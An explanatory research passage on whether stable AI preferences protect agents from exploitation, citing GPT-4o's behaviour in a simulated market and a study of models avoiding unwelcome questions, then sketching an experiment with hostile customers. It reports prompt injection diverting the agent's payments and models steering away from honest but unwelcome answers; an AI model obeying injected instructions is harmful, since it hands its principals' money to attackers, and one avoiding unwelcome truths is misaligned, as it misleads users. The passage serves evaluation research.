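*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's scores were stable across languages and phrasings, but in a separate study using Microsoft's simulated market, the model took the first offer every time, and prompt injection often diverted all its payments. The paper averaged the scores over both orders of the options, which hides any order effect, a weakness that a fast seller can exploit. The comparison covers one model under two very different sets of instructions, so it shows only that stable stated choices don't guarantee resistance to exploitation.

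Consistency can make an agent easier to exploit if its preferences are the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 models tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. The average effect was large enough that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one without the unwelcome answer about 86% of the time. A shop agent that avoided unwelcome answers in the same way might reliably give in to complaints.

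A direct test would first measure an agent's choices among the things a shop trades, such as cash, stock and customer ratings, using the shop's system prompt and tools. Hostile customers would then bargain with that agent, with no price floor in place. To isolate the effect of consistency, researchers could train copies of one model to be more or less consistent, keep their other skills as similar as possible, and see which copies lose more money. Comparing different models wouldn't be enough, because more capable models tend to have fewer preference cycles and may resist tricks better for other reasons.
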